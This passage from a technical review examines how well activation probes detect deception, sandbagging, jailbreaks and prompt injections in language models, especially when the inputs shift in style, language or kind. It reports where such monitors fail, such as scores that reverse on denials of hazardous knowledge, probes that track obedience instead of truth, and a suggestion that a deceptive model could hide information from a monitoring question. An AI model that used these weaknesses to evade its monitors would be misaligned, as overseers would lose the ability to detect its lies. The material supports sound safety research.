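| Trained on four other styles | 34 | 0.983 | 0.932 |

Moving from layer 27 to layer 34 raised the mean by 0.436, and training on styles added 0.062. Kumar lists the change of layer among the study's limitations but credits the whole recovery to the training data in the abstract. The 4B probe trained without styles shows a similar unexplained jump on the same four styles, from an average of 0.778 in the first experiment to 0.916 in the second. The second experiment gives no sign that larger models are more fragile, since the 27B probe trained without styles did as well as the 4B one.

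A developer testing only on ordinary answers would have had no reason to prefer layer 34. AUROC on ordinary answers exceeded 0.996 at every layer past the first 30%, but on styled answers some of those layers differed by more than 0.4. Kumar chose layer 34 during the training with styles, so the styled answers may have helped find the layer as well as fit the weights.

Training on styles still helped on sarcastic answers, the hardest style. Kumar does not report recall, but if scores followed bell curves, recall on these answers would rise from 12% to 41% at a 1% false positive rate. The mean AUROC of 0.983 would correspond to 75% recall at the same rate. Every styled prompt contained an explicit instruction to answer honestly or falsely, so the probe may have learned to recognize that instruction in any style.

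### Lies that score below the truth

Kumar's other two datasets contain different kinds of deception. In one, the model plays a character who deceives somebody. In the other, which Kumar built from a benchmark called MASK, the model gives an answer that contradicts its estimated belief. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the kind of deception it was trained on. The table shows how each probe did on the other kinds.

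| Trained on → tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
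| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

An AUROC of 0.147 means that a random deceptive answer outscores a random honest one only 14.7% of the time. The probe's scores do differ between the two classes, but in the wrong direction. To catch half of these lies, the probe would have to flag at least 70% of the honest answers. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.853 here but lower it to almost zero on the instructed lies, so an operator would have to know which kind of lie the model was telling to decide whether to reverse the scores.

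The choice of layer might also explain these failures, since it mattered so much when the style changed. Kumar retrained the 12B and 27B probes at the layer that suited the test dataset and found no improvement on average. This result is hard to interpret because the baseline mean AUROCs in this check are 0.711 and 0.602, while the corresponding entries in the transfer table average 0.575 and 0.418.

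Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found reversals in other data. They trained probes for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B on 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and dishonest chat answers, and tested the probes on four parts of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues. The table gives results for logistic regression at two depths in the model. The last column gives results for a probe they trained on half of each test set, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive.

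| Part of Liars' Bench | What counts as a lie | AUROC, 20% depth | AUROC, 66% depth | Recall, 66% depth | AUROC, trained on the same test, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | Following orders, the model claims something false about itself, such as being human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 10% | 1.00 |
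| Harm-Pressure Choice | In a harmful context, the model picks an answer it believes is wrong | 0.64 | 0.31 | 76% | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0% | 0.95 |

The recall figures use a default threshold that does not limit false alarms. On Harm-Pressure Choice, the probe caught 76% of lies, but with an AUROC of 0.31 it must also have flagged at least 58% of the truthful answers. More complex classifiers did not reliably help.

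Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. A simpler possibility is that the denials resemble refusals, while the honest answers admit to dangerous knowledge. A probe that associates refusal-like language with honesty would score the honest answers as more deceptive than the denials. The original benchmark paper reported an AUROC of 0.12 for Llama 3.3 70B on the same test, so the reversal is not unique to Mistral.

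### Truth and obedience

A probe that tracks obedience instead of truth can rate wrong answers as more truthful than correct ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) separated the two using questions such as "What is 7+6?" with an instruction to answer in square brackets. They compared the activations on two prepared answers: "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which follows the rule but is wrong. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested usually rated the wrong answer as more truthful, with AUROCs between 0.03 and 0.39.

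Researchers suspect that truth and obedience go together in most training data. Developers train models to be honest, so a false answer usually also breaks a rule. A probe that learns to detect rule-breaking can therefore score well on such data but fail when a model lies because somebody told it to.

Their main test used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of Orwell's Oceania. Three models answered each question twice, truthfully as an ordinary assistant and falsely in character. Only the false answers came with a persona prompt, so a probe could do well by recognizing the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers also placed both answers under the same persona prompt.

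| Training data of the probe (Llama 3.3 70B) | AUROC, each answer under its own prompt | AUROC, both under the persona prompt | AUROC, bracket test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same facts, honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
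| Simple facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The first row shows the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, whose AUROC falls from 0.862 to below chance when the prompt no longer reveals the answer. The last row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. Some of its training examples order the model to answer incorrectly. They labelled both the obedient false answers and the disobedient true ones by correctness, so the probe could not use obedience as a shortcut.

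Its perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising, as they point out, because they built the training data to remove that shortcut. The persona result is stronger evidence because the training data contained no such personas. The AUROC on that test stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, the probe that uses the follow-up question scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but its AUROC was 0.171 when both answers were given under the persona prompt.

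### Does role-play count as deception?

A model playing a flat-earther says something false when it calls the Earth flat, but it may not be deceiving anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count this answer as a lie because it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant. They sampled the ordinary answer five times per question and discarded questions where it was factually wrong. They concede that such role-play is not a clear example of deception, but argue that users receive the same false content regardless of why the model produces it.

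Natarajan and colleagues, by contrast, describe flags on fiction and role-play as false alarms, and think AI companies would want probes that ignore harmless role-play. If a model gives a flat-earther's view at a user's request and the probe doesn't flag it, von Klinski and colleagues would record a missed lie, while Natarajan and colleagues would consider the result correct.

At least three rules for labelling an answer are in use or easy to defend, and they disagree about common cases.

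| Case | Did the prompt call for deception? | Is the answer false? | Does the answer mislead the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys an order to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model tries to lie but gives the right answer | Yes | No | No |
| A user asks for a flat-earther's view and gets it | No | Yes | No |
| A company sets up the persona without telling the user | No | Yes | Probably |
| Every statement is true, but the answer hides what matters | Perhaps | No | Yes |

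Kumar labels the main dataset by the prompt, so failed lies count as deceptive. In Kumar's role-play dataset, all 1,000 deceptive scenarios are labelled deceptive without a check, because there is no factual answer to compare them with. Some of the poor transfer between datasets may therefore come from the labels rather than the activations. The last column is the closest to what people usually mean by deception, but it depends on what the user already knows, which may not appear in the conversation.

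### One general detector or several?

Kumar argues against a single deception direction, partly because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. Kumar chose the dimension along which the activations varied most, which need not be the one that best separates lies from truths. Kumar's ordinary probe also uses a single direction, and its AUROC was at least 0.998. The transfer table is better evidence that a direction learned from one kind of lie may not work for another.

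A shared direction may still exist even when probes transfer poorly. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) removed one probe direction after another, as Youstra and colleagues did for harmfulness, and found between 20 and nearly 100 directions that carried information about deception, depending on the model. A probe trained on one kind of lie could learn a combination of these directions that works only for that kind.

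*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, but failed, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one, so there are directions that cover them all, which the narrower probes had not found.

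The probes failed about as badly on what Ying and colleagues call expectation-inverted lies. In these, the user tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects a false statement and a true one counts as the lie. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary facts, which means it usually scored true statements as more deceptive than false ones. The labels alone could explain this, since the probe was trained to treat true statements as lies.

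Ying and colleagues also found a measure of similarity between two probes that predicts almost perfectly how well one will work on the other's data:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how their dimensions vary together. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, whereas the ordinary angle between the weights explained 56%. A strong relationship is expected, because if probe B ranks its own data almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow B's must do well on that data too. A developer could not use the measure to predict failure on a new kind of lie, because fitting probe B requires labelled examples of that kind of lie.

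Natarajan and colleagues argue for using several probes. They trained 2,000 probes with different system prompts, facts, layers and tokens, and found that the system prompt accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer for only 2.7%. However, they compared just three layers and did not test unusual styles. They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure.

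Using the single probe that did best on average raised the mean AUROC over ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Using the best specialized probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this is an upper bound because the researchers picked each probe by its results on the test data. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets where they knew the kind of deception in advance, the probe for that kind beat the standard one in 12 of 16 cases.

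An AUROC of 0.797 is still low for a monitor. If scores followed bell curves, it would mean about 12% recall at a 1% FPR. Running all 16 probes at once would add false alarms. If each wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, independently of the others, together they would flag 15%. The real figure would be lower because many of the probes' scores rise and fall together, but for the same reason each extra probe would catch fewer lies that the others miss.

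A third approach keeps a single probe but limits what it can learn. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) split the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the training data vary along them. They then used labelled examples of a new kind of deception to choose 8 to 15 components for the probe. With weights learned from role-play scenarios alone, the probe could nearly match one trained directly on the new kind.

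A developer facing an unfamiliar lie has no labelled examples of it, so Yoo and Skapars also tried choosing components without them. A language model described what each component seemed to represent in the role-play data and judged whether it would matter elsewhere. On one insider-trading test, this raised AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881, closing 78% of the gap to the probe that had used labelled examples. On sandbagging, it raised AUROC only from 0.606 to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. Most of the components that the original probe relied on most heavily did not transfer.

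These results are compatible. One direction can cover many kinds of lie when the training data include all of them, but Ying and colleagues did not test their combined probe on a kind left out of training. Training on several kinds of lie is also not enough on its own. When Moustafa and colleagues trained on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together, the mixture was not the best choice for any part of Liars' Bench. All three kinds came from the same chat dataset, and none resembled a model denying that it has hazardous knowledge.

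### Other languages

The best result for deception probes across languages comes from *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), a study of small models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities had an AUROC of 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The probe's input was each activation's similarity to a fixed set of neutral prompts, rather than the activation itself.

A perfect score may mean that the test was too easy. Nyoma elicited lies with a role-play instruction and honest answers with short, direct questions, so a probe could succeed in any of the languages by recognizing the role-play template. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts with filler to match the length of the role-play prompts, the AUROC stayed at 1.000, but padding does not remove the template. The filler can also distort activations. With the same padding, the score of a probe transferred from Qwen to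 another model, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly zero.

Nyoma did change the template in separate tests. Probes trained on role-play lies and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, had a mean AUROC of 0.873 within the same model family. This suggests that the signal is not specific to one template, although Nyoma did not change the language and the template together. Boxo and colleagues found that probes on 1.5-billion-parameter models were no better than chance at recognizing deceptive arguments, another reason to think that false statements about capital cities are an easy case. All five languages are also well represented on the web, so the result may not extend to Amharic or Yoruba.

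A second measure in the study, which needs no labels, records how widely the activations spread across directions. Nyoma interprets a wide spread as a sign of conflict between a model's knowledge and its output. On the smallest Qwen model, the measure was also higher than normal when the model was simply mistaken, so there it partly reflected uncertainty.

### Lies that nobody ordered

Most of these tests instruct the model to deceive, but safety researchers worry most about models that mislead people for reasons of their own. Such cases are hard to collect. Nyoma put social pressure on Qwen to abandon facts it knew, and Qwen did so for 1 of 27. Kumar tried to build a sandbagging dataset from up to 2,000 questions per model and got at most one usable example per model.

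The agreeable answers that Ying and colleagues studied come closer to unprompted deception, because nobody told the model to lie. The model gave one answer when asked plainly and another after a user claimed expertise and stated a different view. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had a low AUROC on these answers, which is a warning that they may miss such deception. However, some of the changed answers may be honest deference to an apparent expert.

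Researchers can also train probes on text from another model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes probes trained on deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) by Llama-3.1-8B to catch sandbagging in stronger models. Because Llama is weaker, even its honest attempts could look like underperformance from a stronger model. Training on the stronger models' own answers would have avoided this problem, but those models might already have been sandbagging when asked to do their best, so some answers labelled honest could have been deceptive.

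The agents in *AgentDecept* act under pressure and use tools, which is more realistic than answering trivia under orders to lie. The researchers ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe could therefore respond only to what the transcript revealed, not to anything represented only inside Gemini. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, the combined detector caught 56.8% of deceptive runs when the target was falsification alone, but 35.9% when it also included concealment and evasive answers.

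None of these studies tests a deception probe on answers written in cipher or on very long transcripts. Von Klinski and colleagues used only single exchanges, although they note that models often drift into strange personas during long conversations. A probe that averages over the whole answer, as the Goldowsky-Dill recipe does, could also miss a single false sentence in a long, otherwise honest report, because the honest text would dilute the signal.

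## How should a held-out test of distribution shift be built?

Many of the probes in the previous sections scored almost perfectly on prompts held out from training, but those prompts were usually a random sample from the same datasets as the training prompts. Such a test measures how well a probe handles prompts similar to its training data. To measure the effect of a shift, a developer has to keep an entire type of input out of training and out of every later choice, including the choice of threshold.

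### Why random splits overstate recall

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin compiled about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. He merged two datasets that shared a system prompt, leaving 17. Six contain only malicious prompts, five only benign ones, and six both.

In such a collection, a classifier can do well without detecting malice. If it recognized the dataset each prompt came from and gave that dataset's more common label, it would be right about 90% of the time. Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset from the activations, and it was right for 89.1% of prompts, so the activations contain most of the information needed. A random split puts every dataset in both the training and test data, so this shortcut works as well in the test as in training.

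Leave-one-dataset-out testing (LODO) removes the shortcut. For example, the developer removes all of Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to make a model reveal a password, from the training data, fits the probe on the other 16 datasets and tests it on Mosscap. The developer then repeats this with each of the other datasets held out in turn, fitting a new probe each time, for 17 rounds in total.

Six of Fomin's datasets come with an official test portion, which allows a direct comparison for the probe on Llama-3.1-8B:

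| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, rest of the dataset in training | Accuracy, whole dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

On Mosscap, the share of missed attacks rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On Enron's ordinary company emails, false alarms rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences for Deepset and SafeGuard may be due to sampling.

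Fomin compared LODO on the whole collection with ordinary cross-validation, which shuffles all the prompts together, trains on four fifths, tests on the remaining fifth and repeats this five times. Under LODO, AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 on Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.999 to 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, and from 0.998 to 0.845 and 0.829 on two small Qwen models. Fomin gives the largest gap as 16.5 points, although the published AUROCs differ by 16.9. David and colleagues later ran the same test on 29 datasets. Their best probe had a mean AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 in an ordinary test.

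Eleven of the 17 datasets in Fomin's LODO test have only one class and therefore no AUROC of their own, so he pooled the scores from all 17 rounds. Each round has a different probe, so the pooled AUROC can also fall because one probe's scores run higher than another's. This misalignment can't fully explain the errors, because AUROC ranged from 0.994 down to 0.655 within individual datasets that have both classes, where a single probe gave all the scores.

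Recall drops more at strict thresholds. When Fomin set the threshold for a 3% false positive rate on the benign datasets, the Llama probe caught between 54% and 88% of malicious prompts, depending on the type of attack. With a threshold set for 0.4%, it caught between 12% and 46%.

An ordinary test, in which training and test data come from the same benchmarks, can also favour the wrong design. *Geometry-Lite* (2026) compares several probes on seven safety benchmarks and nine models. In the ordinary test, a design that uses the difference between class averages at many layers trailed the leading designs by 0.043 AUROC. When the tested benchmark was left out of training, the same design matched a fitted linear probe that also used many layers (both 0.889 AUROC) and beat the best single-layer probe in 46 of 63 comparisons.

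### Do dataset shortcuts cause the gap?

Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero. Ideally each feature stands for one recognizable concept. He trained a probe on these features and checked how each feature's weight changed when a dataset was missing from training:

retention of feature j = the smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets), over all i

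A retention near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below one half. One such feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. With other reasonable cut-offs, the Llama figure would be 14% or 56%.

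In an earlier abstract of *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin offered these shortcuts as an explanation of why the classifiers fail to generalize. When he later removed the 14 features, the mean AUROC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points. He now writes that he does not claim shortcuts cause the gap. *Prompted to Discriminate* goes further and cites the study as finding that shortcuts do not cause the gap.

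The experiment doesn't establish that either. Fomin removed 14 of the 131,072 features, and he suggests that other features took over their role. Some of those may be shortcuts too. The test also used the probe on autoencoder features, while the gaps reported above are for probes on raw activations.

Fomin did run one experiment on raw activations, in which he removed the 16 directions that best identified the dataset. If those directions carried only dataset identity, removing them should have helped. Instead, average LODO accuracy fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing random directions had almost no effect. Results for single datasets varied widely, with a gain of 21 points on one set of email injections and a loss of 34 on InjecAgent. The same directions therefore seem to carry information about both the dataset and malice, although he notes that this doesn't prove a causal link.

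Part of the gap may come from differences in what the datasets count as malicious, rather than from shortcuts. A probe trained without any password-extraction attempts labelled malicious has to generalize to a new kind of offence on Mosscap, as well as to new wording.

### Relatives and duplicates

LODO can still be too easy if a close relative of the missing dataset stays in training. When Fomin left out both of his collections of direct harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports a similar pattern for a probe that detects violations of written rules and unsafe content. The probe's mean AUROC was 0.849 when calibrated on the tested distribution and 0.728 with that distribution left out. With a whole family left out (all the safety data or all the compliance data), it was close to chance, at 0.55 and 0.48.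 A classifier that only counted words also reached 0.728 with one distribution left out, so a text-only baseline is worth running through the same test.

Duplicates can also put test data into training. Fomin found that 10.5% of his collection were exact duplicates shared between datasets, all of them benign. When LODO leaves out one dataset, copies of its prompts remain in the others, so it doesn't eliminate this leak, although Fomin writes that it does. His LODO false positive rates may therefore be somewhat too low. Shifted versions of training prompts cause the same problem, and Kramár and colleagues had to exclude 1,711 of their 2,147 long attacks for this reason.

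### A split matrix

A developer usually has several shifts to test and may want to train on some of them. A split matrix records where each kind of input enters the process. The one that Kramár and colleagues published for their Gemini probes is a good model:

| Kind of input | Training | Choice of threshold | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short benign traffic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short benign security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
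| Benign multi-turn conversations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long benign prompts | No | No | Yes |
| Short attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No | Yes |
| Published jailbreaks | No | No | Yes |
| Attacks rewritten as narratives | No | No | Yes |

Only the rows with "no" in both middle columns test a kind of input that is new to the probe. The multi-turn results show how well the probe handles a shift after a little training on it. No prompt appears in more than one column. The short benign traffic also differs between columns, with no coding prompts in the threshold data and only coding prompts in the test data.

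Other details in the paper do not entirely match its matrix. The sample counts list 429 long attacks and 103 narratives for validation, but the matrix marks both as test-only. The list of training data has no separate entry for benign security questions, but the matrix marks them as used in training. The matrix also has no column showing which data were used to choose a design. Kramár and colleagues chose their main probe after comparing designs by test error, so the test data influenced that choice. A new matrix should have separate columns for choosing the layer, the design and the random seed.

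### What leaks through a choice

Suppose a developer tests a probe at 20 layers on a shifted test set of 100 harmful requests and reports the best score. If the true recall is 80% at every layer, each measured recall has a standard error of about 4 points. If the errors at different layers were independent, the best score would average about 87%. Neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, so the real inflation would be smaller, but the reported recall would still be too high on average.

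When comparing models, Fomin chose the layer and token position by LODO accuracy, which probably makes those LODO results slightly too high. The choice can matter a good deal, since average accuracy on Llama at the same token position was 71.6% at layer 19 and 82.3% at layer 27. To avoid using the test data to make this choice, the developer can run a smaller LODO inside the training data. For example, the developer leaves out each of the 16 datasets other than Mosscap in turn, picks the layer with the highest average accuracy, and only then tests the probe on Mosscap. This takes 16 extra fits for each candidate layer in each of the 17 rounds, which is practical for a linear probe.

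Choosing a random seed by its test error leaks information from the test set in the same way. For four of the ten probe designs that Kramár and colleagues list, choosing among the 100 copies trained with different seeds by test error instead of validation error would have cut the reported error by at least 45%.

Choosing a threshold on the shifted data makes the probe look better than it would in use, because it relies on information that would not be available then. On BIPIA, a dataset of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables, the best threshold in hindsight improved Fomin's F1 by 17 points over the default. A developer may well need a new threshold for a new domain, but must set it on cases that are not in the test. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, for example, uses 40% of each domain's examples to fit the probe, 20% to choose the layer, 20% to set the threshold and 20% for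 a single final test, with no text appearing in more than one part.

### The test, step by step

The following procedure measures one shift, such as a language or a file format, for a probe that has already been trained.

1. Write the same requests in plain and shifted form. If the plain requests came from HarmBench and the shifted ones from somewhere else, a change of topic could account for any difference. Label the versions of each request so that they stay together in every later split.

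2. Shift the benign requests too, and include hard negatives on the same topics. Otherwise a probe can get a perfect score by detecting the new form. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (2026) gives an example from AI agents that read planted instructions. A probe separated attacked runs in which the agent behaved safely from runs without an attack perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. But when every run contained an attack, its AUROC for telling unsafe runs from safe ones was 0.629. Shifting only one class can also hide misses. When Devbunova crossed layout with purpose, the probe that mistook rewritten chat messages for tests also failed to recognize a single test item in conversational form.

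3. Confirm that the meaning and the harm survive. People who know the language or format should judge this without seeing the probe's scores. They should judge the request itself, not the model's answer. If one version fails, drop the request in both forms.

4. Confirm that the monitored model understands the input. In a separate run, ask it to restate each prompt in plain English, or put harmless questions to it in the same form and check the answers. Report recall separately for the prompts it understood.

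5. Freeze everything: the model version, the probe's weights, the layer, the token position, the pooling rule and the threshold. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* also fixes the version of each dataset and assigns each row to a split by its content, so that another team would get the same split.

6. Run the probe once. Report recall and FPR at the frozen threshold, recall after resetting the threshold to a 1% FPR on separate shifted benign prompts, and AUROC. Then fit a new probe on some of the shifted requests and report its results on the others.

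Taken together, the results suggest what went wrong:

| Recall, frozen threshold | Recall, reset to 1% FPR | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Good | The scores of both classes moved together, and a new threshold is enough |
| Low | Low | Good | The activations hold a usable signal that the old weights miss |
| Low | Low | Poor | This kind of probe finds little signal at this layer and position |
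| High, with many false alarms | Low | Good | The old probe reacts to the shifted form itself |

A good score from a refitted probe is the easiest of these results to misread, because the new probe may have learned prompt length or memorized particular requests. The cipher study of content guards therefore used a length-matched null to check for the first problem and an item-level holdout to check for the second.

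### How many cases

For a measured recall p, the number of harmful requests needed for a 95% margin of error d is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.03, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 requests. The same formula applies to false positives.

| Rate to estimate | Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% recall | ±5 points | 138 harmful |
| 90% recall | ±3 points | 384 harmful |
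| 50% recall | ±3 points | 1,067 harmful |
| 1% FPR | ±0.5 points | 1,521 benign |
| 1% FPR | ±0.2 points | 9,508 benign |

Low false positive rates take the most data to measure. If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 benign prompts, the measured FPR is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. This makes recall uncertain too. With the bell curves from the first section, where recall at a 1% FPR is 75%, a threshold with a true FPR of 0.5% would catch 66% of harmful requests, and one with a true FPR of 1.8% would catch 82%. Small sets of hard negatives leave even more uncertainty. The selected Gemini probe raised seven false alarms on 61 benign multi-turn conversations, which is compatible with a true rate between about 6% and 22%.

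These formulas assume that the cases are independent, but prompts from one dataset share an author, a template or a topic. In the LODO test by David and colleagues, accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across the 29 left-out datasets, compared with about 1 point across ordinary random splits. If the 29 datasets are a sample of those a probe might be used on, the mean accuracy is uncertain by about 10 points either way, despite the 168,440 prompts. More prompts from the same 29 sources would barely reduce this uncertainty. Fomin's confidence interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, assumes that every prompt is independent, so it leaves out most of the uncertainty about a new dataset.

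Real deception is so rare that a developer may not have 384 cases, or even 40. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) considers this situation and uses no positive examples for validation, so the layer and other settings have to come from earlier work.

### Why pairs need fewer cases

Using the same requests in both forms also makes the change in recall easier to measure. Suppose a developer tests 400 harmful requests and gets these counts:

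| | Shifted version caught | Shifted version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version caught | 312 | 48 |
| Plain version missed | 8 | 32 |

Recall is 90% on the plain versions and 80% on the shifted ones. McNemar's test assesses this difference using only the 56 requests that the probe detected in one version but missed in the other. It detected 48 of them only in the plain version and 8 only in the shifted version. If the shift had no effect, the split should be about even, and one at least this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million tests.

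With b = 48 and c = 8, the standard error of the change is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(56 − 4) / 400 = 1.8 points

so recall fell by 10 points, give or take 3.5. If the developer had used 400 plain requests and 400 unrelated shifted ones, the margin would be 4.9 points. Matching the paired margin would take about 770 requests of each kind.

Pairing helps because some requests are hard to detect in any form, and comparing each request with itself cancels out that difficulty. If misses in the two forms were unrelated, the margin would be the same as without pairing. Readers need all four counts to calculate a paired margin, but Kramár and colleagues published only the two miss rates for their plain and narrative attacks. The margin for a change in AUROC has no such simple formula, but the developer can estimate it by resampling whole requests, with all their versions, and seeing how much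 the change varies.

### Shifts that nobody listed

A held-out list contains only shifts that somebody thought of. A probe that passes in Swahili, in JSON and at 900,000 tokens may still fail on a format that comes into use next year, so an average over the list doesn't estimate recall on future traffic. Fomin notes that LODO overestimates performance when the datasets were built in similar ways. If the datasets don't resemble real traffic, the result could be too high or too low. Asking people who did not build the probe to propose new shifts would widen the list, though they would miss some shifts too.

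A published test also becomes less useful as developers start to train on it. Wang and colleagues tested their probes on AdvBench without having trained on it, but Llorente-Saguer used it as training data, and so did Balani and Panda. XSTest, written to test for exaggerated refusals, has also been used to train probes. The monitored model may itself have been trained on the published prompts, and might represent them more distinctly than new requests of the same kind. A developer can keep some shifts private and replace them once they have influenced a design, but outsiders then cannot check the result. Publishing the procedure and the retired test sets would let outsiders check at least the older figures.

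## Can broader training, a different read-out or a second monitor restore recall?

Most of the repairs described so far, such as a new threshold for a language or a pooling rule for long prompts, target one shift each. Developers can't anticipate every new form of input, so repairs that also help with unexpected shifts are more valuable. A few repairs do help on unfamiliar data, but at a strict false positive rate the repaired probes still miss about half or more of the attacks.

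### More varied training data

Training a probe on one kind of input may reduce its misses on another. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the training data of an attention probe, the share of narratives it missed fell from 43.39% to 35.50%, although the new prompts were not narratives. Part of this difference may be chance, because the researchers report results for one selected copy of each probe and apparently tested the two on different data. The share of published jailbreaks missed rose slightly, from 2.40% to 3.33%.

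Varied training data is not enough by itself to restore recall. David and colleagues' probe, the one tested with typos, was trained on more than twenty public datasets and still caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts in new datasets.

With the same training data, a different read-out can greatly change recall. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on data without jailbreaks, then tested them on plain attack requests to which they had added published jailbreaks. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 70.48% of these jailbroken requests, and the selected rolling-window probe missed 2.41%. But the selected probe missed 8.58% of the same kind of requests without a jailbreak, so the jailbreak text probably raised its scores. The test included no harmless requests with the same jailbreaks, so it doesn't show whether the probe would flag those too.

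### Asking the model to classify the request

In prompted probing, the developer adds a question after the text to influence what the model represents, then trains the probe on the activation at the end of the question. Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested the method on GPT-4o in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. For example, they asked whether a passage contained violence and told the model to answer yes or no.

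They trained probes for harassment and for violence on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested a shift between single messages and conversations. For both topics and both shifts, the prompted probe ranked unfamiliar passages at least as well as an ordinary last-token probe with equal performance on familiar ones. The benefit was clearer when the language changed. They call the evidence somewhat mixed and report AUROC but not recall.

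The method requires the model to process the passage a second time, inside the new prompt. This pass also produces the model's own yes-or-no answer, which Tillman and Mossing found to be a strong baseline when they had little training data. Combining the answer with the probe did not do much better than the better of the two. They also warn that a deceptive model might recognize the monitoring question and conceal the relevant information, which can't happen with a probe that adds no text.

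In *Prompted to Discriminate*, Elad David and Max Fomin avoid the second pass by adding a suffix on a temporary branch of the key-value cache, as in the typo study. They compare different suffixes to find out which part of the instruction helps. The main one, 29 tokens long, tells the model to begin its response by labelling the input malicious or benign. Another uses the labels A and B without explaining them, and a neutral one only asks the model to read the message carefully.

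Probes were trained on three models and tested on 13 datasets, with each dataset left out of training when it was the test set. Nine of the datasets contain malicious prompts. The table gives the change in AUROC, in points, and the recall at a 1% false-positive rate, averaged over those nine.

| Suffix | Llama: AUROC | Llama: recall | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: recall | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: recall |
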